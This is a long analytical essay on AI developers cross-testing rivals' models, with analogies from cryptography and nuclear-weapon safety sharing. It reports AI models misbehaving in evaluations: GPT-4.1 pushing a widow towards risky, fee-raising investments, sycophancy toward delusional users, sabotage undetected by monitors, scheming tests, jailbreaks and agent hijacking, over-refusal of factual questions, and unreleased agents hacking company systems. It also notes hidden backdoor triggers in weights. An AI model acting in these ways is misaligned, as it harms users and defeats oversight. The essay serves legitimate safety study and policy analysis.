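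GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, they often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a direct request was usually enough. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended cryptocurrency and other risky investments for a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility. Those investments would raise the advisory firm's fees.

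On most of the tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's Claude models or better. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered the user too much. In the worst conversations, models encouraged users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models that did this most often. The Claude models were also better at sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which handicapped OpenAI's models.

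A rival can easily run a model badly without meaning to, and this affected other tests too. Anthropic had built its tool-use set-up for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations.

OpenAI (2025) describes the other half. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on a test of guarding a secret password. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often in tests of whether a model covertly pursues aims its developer wouldn't accept.

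In the jailbreak test, a manual check kept OpenAI from reporting a weakness in a competitor's models that was mostly a grading error. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations, and an automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. The researchers then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. It tended to mark polite redirections as failures, and Claude gave more of them.

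### What changed afterwards

Both companies soon had better models, but neither credits the other's tests for the improvement. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results were public, and reported substantial improvements in sycophancy, made-up answers and resistance to misuse. OpenAI also says Anthropic's findings generally matched research priorities it already had. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, probably too late to shape GPT-5 much.

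Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. Anthropic's own tests had found both weaknesses in Opus 4, so it would have known about them without OpenAI's help.

The exercise had a clearer effect on the tests. Bowman and colleagues write that it revealed many ways to improve Anthropic's evaluations. They still expect joint exercises to be a small part of their work, because coordination takes a lot of effort and outsiders lack experience with a rival's models. They think publishing test materials that anyone can use is more practical.

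The joint safety study by OpenAI and Anthropic didn't end their rivalry. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models over alleged misuse, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025).

### The contract reported in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The draft left out unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

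Reports conflict on what happened to the deal. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the companies were negotiating it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that it had fallen through, relying on a podcast that said the companies had abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

Neither version is well supported. The fullest summary of the original report is *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which dates the lawyers' work to earlier in 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents spent four days hacking OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment.

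The talks took place, probably before July, but nobody has publicly established whether the companies signed an agreement, gave up or just stopped talking. The confusion seems to come from how the story was retold. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, put the talks in the present tense in its headline and in the past in its text. The podcast apparently made the opposite mistake by presenting an unknown outcome as a failure.

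The reported terms would have limited what the testing could achieve. They excluded unreleased models, so any failure the tests found would already have reached customers. The promise not to keep data helps prevent distillation. But if "data" includes the model's answers, the tester would have no record to show a developer who disputed the finding.

Antitrust law was another worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that cooperation between leading companies might break it, according to SBS. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious threats. An agreement to test each other's products is probably legally safer than one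 to slow down, because it doesn't restrict what either company sells.

### Repairs after criticism from abroad

To show that a foreign report led a developer to repair its models, researchers would want results from the same test on models released before and after the report, and some sign that the report caused the improvement. Developers also improve their models unprompted, so a better score isn't enough. Google, for example, had made Gemini 3 Flash far more resistant to public jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash before the Beijing team published its scores for both.

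Jailbreak rates for DeepSeek's models fell from 100% in Cisco's tests to 94% in CAISI's and 45% in the Beijing team's as newer models came out. But the three teams used different requests and attacks, so the drop can't show that the models became safer.

Kimi K2.5 did well against jailbreaks and GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, but neither result shows that Moonshot or Z.ai was responding to a foreign report. CAISI had earlier criticized DeepSeek, a different company, over hijacking.

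The evidence here does not link any repair in a Chinese model to an American or British report, or any repair in an American model to a Chinese report. Developers may have made some such repairs without saying so, since they have little to gain from announcing that a rival country's government found their mistake.

DeepSeek published unflattering results about its own models in September 2025, about two weeks before CAISI's evaluation. According to Parameter, DeepSeek reported that R1 and V3 had slightly above-average safety scores in a comparison with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jailbreaks made every model more harmful, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the open models were the most vulnerable. DeepSeek called R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls.

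The results published with DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* confirmed the main point of Cisco's test eight months earlier, but DeepSeek disclosed the problem without fixing it and left the extra controls to whoever runs the model. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to peer reviewers. At least two of the reviewers worked for organisations outside China. If any foreign critics influenced DeepSeek here, they were most likely the reviewers, who could delay the publication DeepSeek wanted.

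Criticism from an allied country has led a developer to make repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, the company's web-browsing agent, about half the time, and that it had fixed the flaw within one business day. It also said UK AISI had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. OpenAI cooperated with both institutes, and neither sells a competing model.

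### Comparing the cases

| Condition | OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests | CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Users on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can reproduce the failure | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Critic tests its own side | Yes | Yes | No rival side | No rival side |
| Developer hears first | Yes | Not known | Yes | No |
| Channel for reports | Yes | None known | Yes | Public posts |
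| Developer can repair the fault | Yes | In new downloads only | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring it is costly | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes | Yes |
| Critic controls publication | Yes | Yes | Not known | Yes |
| Repair | Not traceable | Not traceable | In one business day | Within days |

In the two cases with a clear repair, the developer could confirm a specific defect and remove it for its users. (The hidden marker in Claude Code was a policy, but Anthropic withdrew it after users exposed it.) The cross-tests met at least as many of the conditions, including advance notice and a working channel. But most of their findings were tendencies, such as flattering the user, which a developer can't remove in the next day's release. It has to retrain the model, usually along with many other changes, so outsiders can't tell which criticism had an effect. The cross-tests may therefore have led to repairs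 that are harder to see.

Critics don't seem to need to test their own side's models to get a developer to act. CAISI included American models in its comparison and no traceable repair followed, while the users who exposed the Claude Code marker had no models of their own to test. An engineer who can reproduce a hijacking doesn't need to know how the critic's models perform. Even-handed testing probably matters more for convincing governments and the public, who can't check the finding themselves.

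Advance notice wasn't necessary to get Claude Code repaired, though it does protect users until a flaw is fixed. Four cases are far too few to separate the effects of the conditions. The critic controlled publication in at least three of them, so they can't show how developers behave when the critic lacks that control.

### Making a warning costly to ignore

In mid-September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading developers test each other's models before release. Each would give its rivals early API access, and the rivals would publicly warn of any failure the maker hadn't resolved, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). He expected the threat of civil or criminal claims to make companies take the warnings seriously. Musk would include "three or four" of the main Chinese companies, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar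 mutuamente*.

Ehsan argues that the same liability gives companies a reason to stay out. A written warning from a rival is evidence that the company knew of the risk, so joining voluntarily creates a record that could be used against it in court. A company can avoid creating that record by refusing to join. He concludes that only a rule binding everyone would work. That seems right for a company whose lawyers think mainly about lawsuits, although OpenAI and Anthropic did volunteer in 2025.

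Liability would be weaker across borders. A Chinese developer with no American assets has little to fear from an American court, and an American developer could tell a jury that a Chinese warning was politically motivated. Pressure from a company's own government may work better. Tencent and Moonshot, for example, released models less able to assist cyberattacks after Beijing proposed its export controls.

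### Where to send a report

A rival can use ordinary coordinated disclosure if the developer accepts reports. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that an odd prompt could make ChatGPT print text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited about 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked that kind of prompt, though the researchers warned that blocking one attack doesn't remove the memorised text. This is a better example of a rival's criticism leading to a repair than anything in the 2025 cross-tests.

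Many findings have no clear route to the developers who could fix the problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard report form, which would make failures easier to reproduce and rank by urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers acting in good faith from legal action. A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

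The legal protection would matter most to a Chinese tester, whose queries can look like distillation and who may be breaking the terms of service just by using the model. The shared centre would be hardest to extend to rival states. Chinese developers would hesitate to trust one in the United States, and American developers would worry about sending triggers to a Chinese company that might have to report them to its government within 48 hours.

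American companies already have a common channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect Chinese attempts at distillation. This shows they can exchange sensitive information quickly when they share an interest, but here that interest is keeping Chinese competitors out.

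### Who edits the findings?

Critics who need a developer's cooperation may have to give up some control over what they publish. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models, because they were downloadable.

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

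Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it didn't seek approval over whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect, but these can include the details a reader needs to judge the risk.

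When two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face hack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings.

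The evaluators also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. This is a harder problem than redaction, because readers can see where text was blacked out but not where the evaluators softened it. A contract guaranteeing editorial independence wouldn't solve it as long as the company decides whom to invite back.

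Both companies have since published terms. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and said it could require narrow redactions but couldn't veto their reports. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the four may see, which depends on the evaluation and can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

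### Why cryptographers welcome foreign attacks

In cryptography, researchers routinely attack designs from other countries, and the designers usually thank them. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-1, a government standard for turning any file into a 160-bit fingerprint called a hash. People used it to check that a file or signature was genuine, which works only if nobody can find two different files with the same hash, known as a collision.

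An attacker can always look for a SHA-1 collision by brute force. Among *k* random files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair has the same hash with probability 1/2¹⁶⁰, so a collision becomes likely when *k* is around 2⁸⁰. In 2005 Wang Xiaoyun of Shandong University, with Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, showed how to find one in fewer than 2⁶⁹ steps, which is about 2,000 times less work. That was still too much for most attackers, but it proved that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended.

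The US government acted on this finding rather than treating it as a Chinese attack on an American product. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to move their digital signatures to stronger hash functions by the end of 2010. It then ran an open international competition for a new standard, which a European team won. Politics did intrude when Wang couldn't get an American visa in time for the main cryptography conference in 2005, so Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, announced her team's latest improvement for her.

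Experts accepted the finding almost at once, but replacing SHA-1 was slow because so many systems relied on it. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first actual collision only in 2017, and NIST has given agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

The same openness also exposes mistaken attacks. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the kind that underlie new encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A correct algorithm would have cast serious doubt on that approach. Eight days later Hongxun Wu at Berkeley and Thomas Vidick at the Weizmann Institute in Israel independently found an error in one step. Chen acknowledged the error in a note added to his paper, said he couldn't fix it and thanked them both.

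Cryptographers can work this way because the designs are public, anyone with the right training can check the results, and the designers usually have no product to defend. NIST publishes every detail of a hash function. Anyone with a laptop can confirm a collision by hashing the two files, and specialists can check a mathematical argument line by line, whatever country its author lives in. NIST earned nothing from SHA-1, so it had no customers to lose by replacing it.

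Only some criticisms of AI models are easy to check. Open-weight models are public except for their training data, but the leading American models are closed. A single jailbreak is easy to check if the critic shares the prompt. An attack success rate is much harder to check, especially when the test set is private, as CAISI's test sets are.

The greatest difference between AI developers and NIST is that the developers have products to defend. DeepSeek and OpenAI both lose business if customers believe a rival's report, so they have a reason to dispute it even when it is right. They also can't switch, as NIST did, to a design that experts have already tested for years, because every model that might replace a faulty one is new.

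## What does nuclear history show about helping a rival to be safe?

A government that worries about a rival's technology can point out flaws and also give the rival the means to prevent a failure. The United States has had to decide several times whether to help rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could kill people far outside the country that owned the weapon, and another government might mistake it for an attack. Despite these dangers, American officials shared safety technology with some rivals but withheld it from others.

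In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country needs more than willingness to help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer. Officials can pass on a simple safety idea in a speech or a document, but a complex safety technology also depends on know-how that engineers gain through practice and never fully write down. Explaining the technology would often also reveal how the weapon works. Ding concludes that a country can transfer such technology only when its engineers already meet and trust the engineers on the other side. He tests this on four cases, all with the United States as the potential provider.

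### Coded locks and the Soviet Union, 1961–1963

Ding's main example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, lists four things such a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless.

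The danger in the Soviet case was that someone would fire a Soviet weapon without an order from Moscow. The two countries' weapons scientists had almost no contact, but the idea of a coded lock was simple enough to share without it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks at a public arms-control conference in Michigan. Telling the Soviet Union about them carried little risk, since knowing that a lock exists doesn't help anyone guess its code. It is hard to establish whether Soviet designers built their own locks because of what they heard.

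Later American locks would have been harder to share. Engineers built them deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and some versions disabled the weapon after someone entered several wrong codes. To fit one to a rival's warhead, American engineers would have had to learn how that warhead worked or explain how their own worked.

The rival would also have had to trust a lock it was given. A lock that can block a weapon might contain a hidden backdoor, such as a second code that lets the giver disable the weapon in a war, and the recipient can't easily rule this out by inspecting the finished lock. A description is less risky because the recipient's engineers can build the lock themselves, but a description probably isn't enough for a complex lock.

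An episode from another field shows how copying from a written description can go wrong. Max Fowler, a physicist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, followed the published work of his Soviet counterpart Alexander Pavlovskii for 17 years before they met in 1982. Both used explosives to compress magnetic fields and produce huge bursts of power. The US Air Force was so impressed by Pavlovskii's results that it asked Los Alamos to copy one of his generators. Fowler recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) that the copy did better than the published description in one respect but worse in the one he cared about. Either missing know-how or an overly optimistic paper could explain the shortfall.

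### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together in 1988, on measuring the yields of each other's nuclear tests. In 1974 the two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither had ratified it, partly because neither could measure the other's tests precisely. By the mid-1980s about 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva.

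Some of the American accusations probably came from an error in how the United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains that the hard rock at the Soviet site absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. British seismologists corrected for this better and got lower yields, and experts eventually accepted their figures. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation in 1974, writes that it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

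The American government wanted to use a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole near the one that holds the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Close to a nuclear explosion, the speed of the shock wave depends on the explosion's power, or yield, so technicians can calculate the yield from that speed. The drawback was that inspectors had to work at the rival's test site, close to its bomb.

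The two governments agreed to try this in the Joint Verification Experiment. In January 1988 a team of 20 became the first Americans to visit a Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet hosts let them bring their own drilling rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. On 17 August both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada that cost $25 million and was carried out only for the experiment. On 14 September they measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

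Both sides were satisfied with the results. Negotiators then completed new rules that allowed this kind of measurement for any test above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September 1990, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, and it took effect that December. Soviet teams monitored only two American tests under the new rules before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never monitored a Soviet test because Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing in 1991.

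The personal contacts lasted longer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, considered them the experiment's main result, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He later ran Russia's atomic energy ministry, where he supported cooperation with the American laboratories.

Unofficial contacts had also helped bring about the experiment, but accounts differ on which ones. Arms Control Wonk credits a private monitoring project by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, said in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that he had been told in Russia that the idea came from talks between the two countries' science academies. DeVolpi (2012), in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, recalls that the American weapons laboratories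 had systematically opposed such overtures during the Cold War.

### Russia, 1994–2007

After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia inherited a huge nuclear arsenal and had little money to guard it. American officials feared that weapons or bomb material would be stolen or sold. Congress redirected about $400 million a year to help secure and dismantle the arsenal, but the official programme was slow to improve the security of nuclear material.

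The laboratories made faster progress, according to their own staff. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design warheads, visited Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. The two sides began with basic physics, including the explosive generators that Fowler and Pavlovskii had worked on, and then moved to protecting nuclear material. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement that allowed the laboratories to exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads. Of the cases Ding studied, this cooperation is the only one he counts as a successful transfer of complex technology.

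The case fits his theory well, since many of the engineers had known each other for years. But Russia also needed American money, and the United States was unusually afraid of what might happen without its help. The same political thaw made both the 1988 experiment and the cooperation possible, so we can't tell how much the friendships added.

### China, 1990–1999

China had asked for help with PALs long before the period Ding studies. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s and took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the Energy Department refused, arguing that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. That argument was weak because the treaty bars countries from giving anyone a nuclear weapon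 and from helping non-nuclear states acquire one, whereas China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and counts as a nuclear power under the treaty.

By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on careful procedures to keep its weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which means that a warhead produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. An accident at a Chinese base could therefore have caused a nuclear explosion.

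Scientists from the two weapons programmes had visited each other several times by then. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues toured China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang. Their hosts expressed particular interest in working together on weapon safety, but that same week they carried out a nuclear test elsewhere in China without telling Hecker. Some of the American visitors also had mixed purposes. Three of the five who toured the Chinese test site in 1990 were associated with intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it.

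The US government then approved a programme between the laboratories but limited it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies oversaw it. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because they didn't work on the permitted topics. The programme's high point was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to protect and track nuclear material.

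Allegations of espionage ended the exchanges the following year. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held secret information about seven American warheads, including details of the submarine-launched W-88. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced nuclear weapons. The press and the FBI focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

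A more careful assessment that year, by a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, found that China had obtained warhead secrets through espionage and that these had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to examine the value of contacts between the laboratories, including for safety. Hecker ran Los Alamos for most of the years in question, so he has a reputation to defend, but he accepts the panel's finding that the espionage happened. He argues that nobody has proved the accusations against Los Alamos, and that the United States lost one of its few views into the Chinese programme when the exchanges were cut off.

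China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When its scientists showed interest in resuming in 2004, the general in charge of the programme wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials were willing to call it legal, but after the Cox report they wouldn't call it beneficial. The Chinese scientists had a personal reason to insist, because much of the Chinese public now believed that the scientists' achievements were stolen.

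American cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) also describes workshops on nuclear terrorism that Stanford University held with analysts from the Chinese weapons programme. Chinese weapons scientists had been working with Russian ones since the early 1990s, and Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped China with PALs (locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons). The United States may therefore have lost influence by refusing to share the technology, without keeping it from China.

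### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, raising fears that extremists or a rogue officer might get hold of a weapon, or that someone might fire one at India without authority. These fears became more urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States offered simpler help with guarding nuclear sites but withheld advanced locks.

American and Pakistani weapons engineers had hardly ever worked together. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a secret "kill switch", and they didn't want Americans to learn how or where they kept their weapons. All of this supports Ding's argument. But the Nonproliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been for China, because Pakistan isn't one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. Lawyers might have blocked the help even if the engineers had had close ties.

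### Was it trust or politics?

Hecker's history fits Ding's theory in that American engineers had much weaker ties with Chinese engineers than with Russian ones, and less technology changed hands. But the Chinese weapons designers wanted to discuss safety, and the Americans who knew them wanted to help. Officials in Washington stopped them by restricting the topics they could discuss, which then weakened the ties. The failed attempt to resume in 2004 fits the theory even less well, because Hecker and his Chinese counterparts had known each other for ten years and a dispute over one word still stopped them.

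Ding could answer that a complex transfer requires trust between engineers, even if trust isn't enough. All four cases fit that claim, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the United States shared when its leaders thought the danger outweighed the political drawbacks. Four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations, especially since the United States was the possible giver in all of them and its government decided which engineers could meet. A safer conclusion is that officials who want to transfer complex technology in an emergency will probably find it much harder if their engineers have never met.

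### Do safer weapons encourage bigger risks?

Helping a rival could backfire if a government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons takes more risks with them. America's own behaviour provides some evidence for this. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe because he worried about the weapons' security, and let it resume once there were plans to fit them with locks called PALs. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also made it acceptable to station more weapons abroad.

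The usual reply is that the extra risk-taking would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. Suppose a rival deploys 100 weapons, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If locks reduce the risk for each weapon by 90%, the rival would have to deploy 1,000 weapons to bring the total risk back to that level.

This arithmetic covers only accidents and unauthorised use. A lock doesn't prevent a launch that the government orders, and if a government trusts the locks enough to keep its weapons assembled and close to the border, it may be quicker to use them in a war. That is a serious concern for a country like Pakistan, which reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Some kinds of help, such as better guards and records for stored bomb material, avoid this problem because they don't make any weapon readier to fire.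 Withholding help also doesn't guarantee restraint. China's arsenal has grown to perhaps 600 warheads, and most of that growth came long after the exchanges ended.

### From warheads to AI models

People who write about AI now often cite the nuclear precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety to PALs and argues that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest.

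Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology applies fairly well to AI. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment with malicious code, a one-line reminder made Claude far more careful but helped the Chinese models much less. Anyone can copy that line, just as anyone could copy the idea of a coded lock. But it seems to work well only in models whose training has prepared them to act on it, and that training is the complex part. It depends on data, software and many small decisions, which a company can't fully explain without revealing how it makes its models capable.

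The backdoor problem also applies to AI. A Chinese company that received a finished safety filter from an American one would have to worry about what else the filter did, particularly after the hidden marker in Claude Code. Having the filter's weights wouldn't remove that worry, because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden trigger. A written training method that the recipient carries out with its own data would be easier to accept.

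Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The American government owned its locks and could choose to share them, whereas private companies own most of the best AI safety methods. Sharing the locks carried no commercial risk, but sharing an AI safety method can cost a company sales, because customers choose AI products partly for their reliability. AI researchers in rival countries also have much more contact than weapons scientists did in the 1960s. They read each other's papers and use each other's tests, which should make transfer easier than Ding's cases suggest. However, much of that contact is between people at universities and public institutes, rather than between the engineers who train the leading models.

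It also matters whether the person who controls the system wants the protection. The owner of a nuclear weapon wants a lock on it, and someone who runs an AI agent wants a defence against hijacking. A shared method for training refusals is less like a lock, because people who download a model to misuse it can remove the refusals.

The argument about risk-taking is stronger for AI than for warheads, because building ten times as many warheads takes years and a great deal of money, while running ten times as many copies of an agent takes only more computing power. If better training cuts an agent's failure rate from 10% to 1%, and companies then give it 20 times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. A lower failure rate alone therefore doesn't mean less harm, though the extra tasks may be worth the extra failures.

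RAND suggests avoiding technical cooperation for now and discussing subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, so that the United States doesn't help China build more capable AI. Hecker's experience partly supports this caution. He believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, and that China's weapons programme later adopted much of the American approach. But the exchanges of the 1990s also had safe topics, which left out the weapons designers. Talks on AI incident reporting could likewise involve only policy staff. If a serious failure later required engineers from both countries to work on a repair together, which RAND thinks possible, they would not have met before.

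## Which safety knowledge can rivals share today?

RAND advises keeping to policy subjects and doesn't distinguish between kinds of technical safety work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide that work into four areas and consider the risks of rivals cooperating on each. They favour cooperation on written safety procedures and methods for checking claims over cooperation on testing models. This is a problem for efforts to have rivals find each other's safety failures, which would rely on such testing.

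### Four risks in four areas

One risk of cooperation is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks. Cooperation may also help the rival more, which worries whichever country is ahead. It may expose secrets that aren't about AI. For example, two countries can't jointly estimate what AI hackers could do to their power grids without describing the grids. It may also give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a backdoor in software that both sides use.

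The paper weighs these risks for verification research (ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into it), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and research software) and evaluations.

| Area | Makes AI more capable generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely, because it mostly confirms existing claims | Avoidable if partners check only facts that both already know | A real risk, since partners may learn about chips or data-centre security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance; public development makes this harder |
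| Protocols | Little risk, because they write down existing methods | Minimal where both sides know the methods | Little risk if they leave out sensitive subjects | No contact with AI systems, but a country can push standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because research tools also speed up ordinary AI development, though many such tools already exist | Possible, though partners can see how a rival uses a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
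| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may treat a hard test as a target | A real risk, because methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it | High for hacking, low for bias | Low for a shared list of questions, higher if partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are less challenging subjects than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the latter two. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and their judgement covers only risks. Protocols rank well mainly because they contain little that the other side doesn't already know, which also limits the benefit of sharing them. Verification research looks less clearly suitable than the ranking suggests, since two of its four entries describe serious problems.

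### Why evaluations are harder to share

To learn how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and its developer can use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which was useful to testers but also improved performance on many tasks. The system prompts of some reasoning models now include this instruction.

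Developers can also train models on tests of dangerous abilities. Training by trial and error needs tasks and an automatic way to recognise success, and a good hacking evaluation provides both. RAND makes the same point about tests of offensive hacking. Such tests may also contain expert knowledge about real targets. A joint exercise may require each side to give the other access to its models and test systems.

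These worries hardly apply to a test of whether a chatbot makes false or biased statements, which the paper lists as a less sensitive subject. Training an agent on a hijacking test should make the agent harder to hijack, so there is little danger that the training would strengthen a rival's attack abilities. But sharing the test is still risky because its items are attacks that people could use directly, and some will work on other companies' agents.

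### Where RAND draws the line

RAND's January 2025 commentary would exclude technical work more broadly from what rivals share. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards highly rated ones. A company can use this to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but also follow Communist Party ideology. RAND adds that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs that were no safer.

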